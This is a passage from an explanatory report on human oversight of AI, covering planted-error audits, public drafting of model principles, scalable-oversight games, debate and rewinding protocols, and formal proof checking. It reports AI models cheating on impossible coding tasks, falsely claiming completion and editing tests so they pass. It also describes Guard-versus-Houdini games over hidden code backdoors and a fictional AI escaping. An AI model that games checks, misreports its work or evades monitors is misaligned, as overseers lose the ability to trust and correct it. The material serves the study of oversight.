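The power to halt the whole system matters because some faults show up only across many cases. A Robodebt employee who noticed that the income calculation was wrong could have corrected one notice, but the same mistake would have gone out in thousands of others. The EDPS adds that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

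The organisation also has to find out whether its overseers catch errors. One audit looked at VioGén, which Spanish police use to judge how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. Officers had accepted its recommendation 95% of the time. Like the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, that figure could reflect either good recommendations or officers who had stopped questioning them.

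An organisation can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors, because it then knows which outputs are wrong. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. Anthropic's study of approval prompts was the same kind of test. In the database example, the company could occasionally show the developer a command that names the wrong table and set the software to block it whatever she answers.

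Such tests need enough planted errors to be informative. If an overseer catches 40 out of 50, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or overseers may learn to spot the tests and still miss the subtle mistakes that the organisation is worried about.

Reviewing a sample of past decisions takes less work but misses rare errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and ten are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average and would have about a 35% chance of containing none. Even when the sample includes an error, the reviewer finds it only after the decision has taken effect.

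Individual measures on the checklist have some support. The EDPS cites research showing that people who see a system fail during training are less prone to automation bias. But neither of its documents reports a trial comparing organisations that adopt the whole checklist with those that don't. The Parliament Magazine article argued for mandatory tests of human oversight while the AI Act was still a proposal, but the final Article 14 does not include them.

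### Letting the public help write the rules

Members of the public can also help write the principles a system should follow, before anyone oversees its individual decisions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, the list of principles used in Constitutional AI. Participants voted on proposed rules through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

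Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. The organisers favoured statements with support in every group, using a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. Here is how it treats two invented statements when the groups are the same size:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| B | 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.43 |

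A simple average would rank the statements equally, but the score puts A first because the groups disagree about B. Scoring this way makes it harder for a large group to impose its views on a smaller one.

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, and the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion. Because the two lists differed in many ways, the experiment can't show which principles caused the difference in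 bias.

In 2025, OpenAI sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices, rather than write rules. It then compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft possible changes, some of which it adopted. Ranking answers is easier for participants than drafting principles, but someone then has to work out what rule a ranking implies. Unlike the 2023 exercise, this one did not compare models trained on different rules, so it is better evidence of a change in the document than of a change in how the models behave.

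In both cases, the company chose the method and decided the final text. A thousand carefully chosen people can represent a country's opinions reasonably well, but the 2023 participants were all American, while people all over the world use the models. Selecting statements that every group supports also works best on questions where people already agree. If one group wants a model to put individual liberty first and another wants it to put the common good first, both statements will score badly and neither will reach the constitution. Developers will still have to decide how the model answers questions on which the two conflict.

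## What fails when systems outrun their overseers in skill, speed and volume?

An AI system that is more skilled than its overseer can make errors the overseer would not recognise, however long they looked. A system that is only faster can act before anyone has finished reading, and one that produces enough work can exceed what its reviewers have time to check, even if every item is easy to judge. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume, but does little about speed and almost nothing about skill.

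### Skill: the rating gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game and measured how the overseer's chances change with the players' abilities. One model, the Guard, tries to catch another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets a rating for each role, based on its results, using the Elo formula from chess:

`chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))`

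A Guard wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 36% of the time when it is rated 100 points lower, and 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower.

These ratings describe skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern. They then ran four games that resemble oversight:

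| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success against a system 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
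| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

A debate judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the debate result is not as much better than the others as it looks. In Backdoor Code, the more able Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors were no harder to spot when a more able model had written them.

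The estimates in the last column allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly more able one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. Suppose one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and the final system is 500 points more able than the first overseer. The best number of steps then depends on how large an advantage the Guard has over a Houdini of equal general ability:

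| Steps in the chain | No advantage | 200-point advantage | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 36% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 49% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 47% |

Intermediate overseers help only if an overseer can catch a model of equal ability more easily than that model can evade it. Even when the overseer has a 400-point advantage, the best chain in this example fails half the time.

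The published percentages are unreliable as forecasts. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so a gap of 400 is wider than any the researchers observed. To extrapolate, they had to assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond that range and that the steps in a chain fail independently. The Houdinis were instructed to deceive but not trained to do so, and every Guard was a model, so the study has no rating for a human overseer. The slopes are more useful, and they suggest choosing protocols in which added ability helps the overseer more than the adversary. Debate had that property on three of the four sets of questions tested.

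### Speed: actions that do not wait

Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds and a reviewer needs two minutes to judge an action. The agent will have taken 12 more actions before the first verdict arrives. If it has to wait for each verdict, it takes 13 times as long. Adding reviewers would not shorten the two minutes, and they cannot work in parallel when each action depends on the last.

Making the agent wait only before irreversible actions adds much less delay. If one action in 100 is irreversible, the average time per action rises from 10 seconds to 11.2. The reviewer can examine the rest afterwards, provided that the software can undo them and that a person or program has correctly identified the irreversible ones.

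### Volume: what a random audit can find

A reviewer who spends six hours a day reading code changes, at 15 minutes each, gets through 24 a day, or about 500 a month. If agents produce 10,000 changes a month, one reviewer can read 5% of them, and reading them all would take 20 reviewers.

The alternative is to read a random sample. If m of n changes are bad and the reviewer reads k of them, then

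`chance that the sample contains a bad one = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)`

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good changes. With 500 changes read out of 10,000:

| Bad changes | Chance that the sample contains one | Chance that the reviewer finds one, if they recognise 40% of those they read | Bad changes nobody reads, on average |
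|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 9.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 47.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 95 |

The 40% is close to the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. A sample of this size is likely to reveal a widespread problem but very unlikely to catch a single disastrous change. It also leaves 95% of the bad changes unread however many there are, so its value depends on what the organisation does after finding one. Even if a reviewer who never misses an error reads 60 random changes and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad changes could still be nearly 5%.

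Reviewers can improve on random sampling by first reading the changes they judge riskiest, but they then also need a random sample to learn which risks they are missing.

Volume already appears to be stretching reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield) includes an analysis of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes with any human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, although the fall was smaller among projects that were active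 throughout.

With nearly three times as much code and a little over a third as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be about the same. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code, though the two figures come from different groups of changes. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer faults, or that automated reviewers now catch the simple ones. The data come from public projects, and leading laboratories may work differently.

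### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding as well as the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people then attend a meeting at short notice. It resembles an oral thesis examination and has a suggested limit of 90 minutes. They may use an AI assistant to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

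The auditors check what people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since. At least one person must show a thorough understanding of each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. Familiarity with the results is enough, and nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. Repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's authority to release anything.

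Random audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single bad change. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one piece they don't understand. If they don't understand 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

No laboratory has piloted the scheme, so there is no evidence yet on whether auditors would agree on grades or whether teams could pass by cramming. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might itself improve reviews. Commercial pressure is the larger obstacle, because an audit with real consequences would limit AI research to the speed at which people can understand it, and a company in a race has reasons to loosen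 the standard. Even a team that can explain every step of an experiment can still share the mistaken assumption behind it.

### How few judgements could be enough?

If people can't read everything, a protocol could direct them to the few places that decide the question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. This number is called the debate query complexity.

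Suppose the answer comes from a computation made of a billion simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every one. Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 30 bits because 2^30 is about a billion, and then reads three more: the two inputs to that operation and Alice's result. In general,

`bits read ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3`

The number of bits a judge must read also has a lower limit. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 20 bits can choose among only about a million places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that roughly this number, which grows with the logarithm of the input's length, is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can decide.

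The result concerns how much the judge reads and shouldn't be taken as a count of human judgements. The judge in the example compares three bits with a rule, but a person may need a day to decide whether a study is sound. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, Bob might know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find the faulty line, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. The researchers list both issues as open, along with whether debates between real models behave this way.

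When each step requires human judgement, the amount of checking depends on how fragile the argument is. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that rests on a majority of 99 papers. If 50 of them support it, one bad paper among those 50 overturns the conclusion, so somebody has to check them all.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to oversee an AI without a second AI. Debate, which uses two, works only if one of them argues for the truth, and an overseer who trusts neither has no guarantee of that. *How to Avoid Debate* had already removed this assumption for some problems, but its method required a lot of work from the checker. Guan and colleagues reduce that work by restoring the model to an earlier state, which an overseer can't do with a person.

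Say that a model has judged whether a company broke the law, and its verdict rests on thousands of small questions that a lawyer could answer. The check runs as follows:

1. The model commits to a complete record of its answers to the small questions and of how they lead to the verdict. It does not send the record, which would be too long to read.
2. The checker asks for one entry, restores the model to the moment just after it fixed the record, and asks for another. The model cannot adjust an answer to fit earlier questions, because it has no memory of them.
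3. From a few entries, the checker tests whether the record really leads to the verdict. This step uses error-correcting codes, which spread any inconsistency across the whole record so that a small sample reveals it.
4. The checker puts a random sample of the small questions to the lawyer and compares the answers.

The method requires a robust verdict, meaning one that stays the same if a small share of the answers change. A false verdict must then rest on many false answers, and a random sample will probably include one. If a false verdict needs more than 31% of the answers to be wrong, each random check has less than a 69% chance of landing on a correct answer. The chance that every check does so is below 2.5% with ten checks and below one in two trillion with 77. If changing 1% of the answers could overturn the verdict, reaching the one-in-two-trillion level would take about 2,800 checks.

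In one experiment, a six-pixel digit classifier like the one in the 2018 debate paper stood in for the human, and the full computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million of its guesses. The checker needed a median of 74 to 80 guesses, regardless of the size of the vote. However, Guan and colleagues point out that for a plain majority vote, the checker could have sampled about that many guesses itself, without a proof. They also chose images with robust answers. The experiment shows that the software works, but it doesn't show that ordinary work has the structure the method needs.

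Rewinding also fails if the model can record the earlier questions somewhere the restore does not reach, such as in a file or on the internet. Both rewinding and debate treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so if every lawyer would misread the same clause, even a perfect protocol would reproduce the misreading.

### When AI does the safety research

That last weakness is central to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI (2026). They examine a popular plan for aligning very capable systems, in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research and each generation helps establish that the next is safe. The end product is an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even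 if no agent tries to sabotage it.

A task is crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, and fuzzy if they can't. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely test what a powerful model would do if it could cause serious harm. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and must judge how much these reveal about that behaviour. If people's judgement on such questions is systematically wrong, agents trained on their approval will learn the same errors.

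Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose that a body of research contains 80 plain errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Share of all errors that reviewers catch | 74% | 35% |
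| Errors left after review | 26 | 17 |

The research has improved, since fewer errors survive review. But reviewers who still believe they catch 74% of errors will find nine and conclude that about three remain, when 17 do. The danger in this example comes from misplaced confidence, and would be greater if training also created new subtle errors, as reward hacking can.

Bowkis and colleagues' other main concern is how to add up evidence. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, about fifty times higher, even if every paper is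 free of mistakes. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Agents are likely to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share their training and their blind spots. Debate does not obviously help. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgements combine several. They suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence simply add up, but not when there is a hidden dependence between them.

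The argument's premise that agents produce flawed work and misreport it has good support. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of attempts. But those errors were detected. The claim that agents' remaining errors will be harder to find than human researchers' errors is a prediction, and the paper reports no experiment comparing the two.

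A good reply is that science has always progressed despite flawed judgement, because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Agents could speed that up by repeating experiments and challenging each other's conclusions at a scale no human field could match. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects errors, but answer that an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their answer is strong for a system that could do irreversible harm at its first release, but weaker if companies can release models gradually and withdraw them.

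Another reply is that agents trained on tasks with clear answers may carry their good behaviour over to tasks without them. For example, models already write well, though nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people can recognise good writing, so raters could supply a reliable signal for it. Where people can't recognise a good answer, they also can't confirm that the good behaviour carried over.

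The most practical response is to rely on less evidence, since a safety case resting on three decisive experiments would be easier to check than one resting on 500 papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them. They also propose a direct test of their argument, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Until someone runs this test, the argument is a good reason to distrust agreement among similar studies, but not a basis for estimating how often the plan would fail.

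### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The gap can also widen from the human side. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the abilities that people need to oversee them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made a similar point about control rooms in 1983. Theirs is a position paper with no new data, so its claim depends on the studies it collects and on others like them:

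| Evidence | What it found | Distance from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) | Developers learning a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code | Measures skills people failed to gain, over a short period |
| An essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) | People who used a language model had weaker brain connectivity and remembered less | Essays are not oversight, and connectivity is not a measure of skill |
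| Accounts by developers | Reviewing agents' work is dull, and they feel distant from the code | No measure of errors missed |

Shen and Tamkin's experiments are the strongest evidence here, partly because they randomly assigned people to use AI or not and tested reading and debugging code, which are skills a reviewer needs. They suggest that a beginner who learns with AI may never become a good overseer. They don't show that an expert gets worse, and none of these studies followed experienced overseers for months to measure whether they caught a smaller share of errors over time.

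Experts seem to be practising less, at least. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An overseer who no longer reads code may lose the ability to read it well, or may be spending the time on something more useful.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is persuasive about why the job is hard, but it doesn't show that the person's skill declines. Falling performance over a long session, like that of the testers in Anthropic's approval study, could be fatigue, which rest would reverse.

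Fatigue and lost skill need different remedies. Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired reviewer. For lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to rate employees.

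An organisation could test the claim by planting known errors, randomly assigning some reviewers to a day of unassisted work each week, and comparing the two groups' catch rates after six months. To reliably detect a difference between 60% and 50%, it would need nearly 400 planted errors in each group, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. A large company could feasibly do this, and the results would also show whether the practice days are worth the time.

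### Where a machine can do the checking

A system that writes formal proofs can be far more capable than its overseers without its work becoming harder to check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from results already established. The proof must be written in a formal language that leaves no step to intuition. Lean's result does not depend on how clever or persuasive the prover was, and the program can check thousands of pages without becoming less accurate.

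In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Because of the Lean proof, people did not have to verify every step themselves, but they still had to check that the formal statement, with its definitions and assumptions, meant what they intended.

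The remaining check, whether the formal statement matches what was wanted, is much smaller but still matters. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. A programmer represents the balance in Lean as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean accepts a proof immediately, because no natural number is negative. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so taking 5 from 3 gives 0. A customer with £3 could withdraw £5 and the proof would still be valid, because the mistake is in how the programmer translated the bank's requirement into Lean.

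Most work has no statement worth proving. Li and colleagues describe an agent that carries out a social science project. A program could confirm that every number follows from the data, but the agent might have calculated hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and reported only the most surprising. Whether that is acceptable depends on norms that the person who set the task probably never wrote down. Software tests are an intermediate case. They run automatically, but they cover only what someone thought to test, and agents have sometimes edited them so that they always pass.

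A proof can also establish only what follows from a description of a drug, a bridge or a neural network, not whether the description is accurate. The claim "this model will not deceive its users" has no agreed formal definition, and researchers who wrote one would still have to judge whether it captured what they care about.

Even so, overseers can often separate out a part that a machine can check. In the earlier database example, no proof could show that the agent had cleaned up the database well, because that depends on what the developer wanted. But the database can reject any command from the agent that would delete `customers`, however capable the agent is and however many commands it sends. The developer has to get that rule right only once, and can then focus on the changes that no rule covers.
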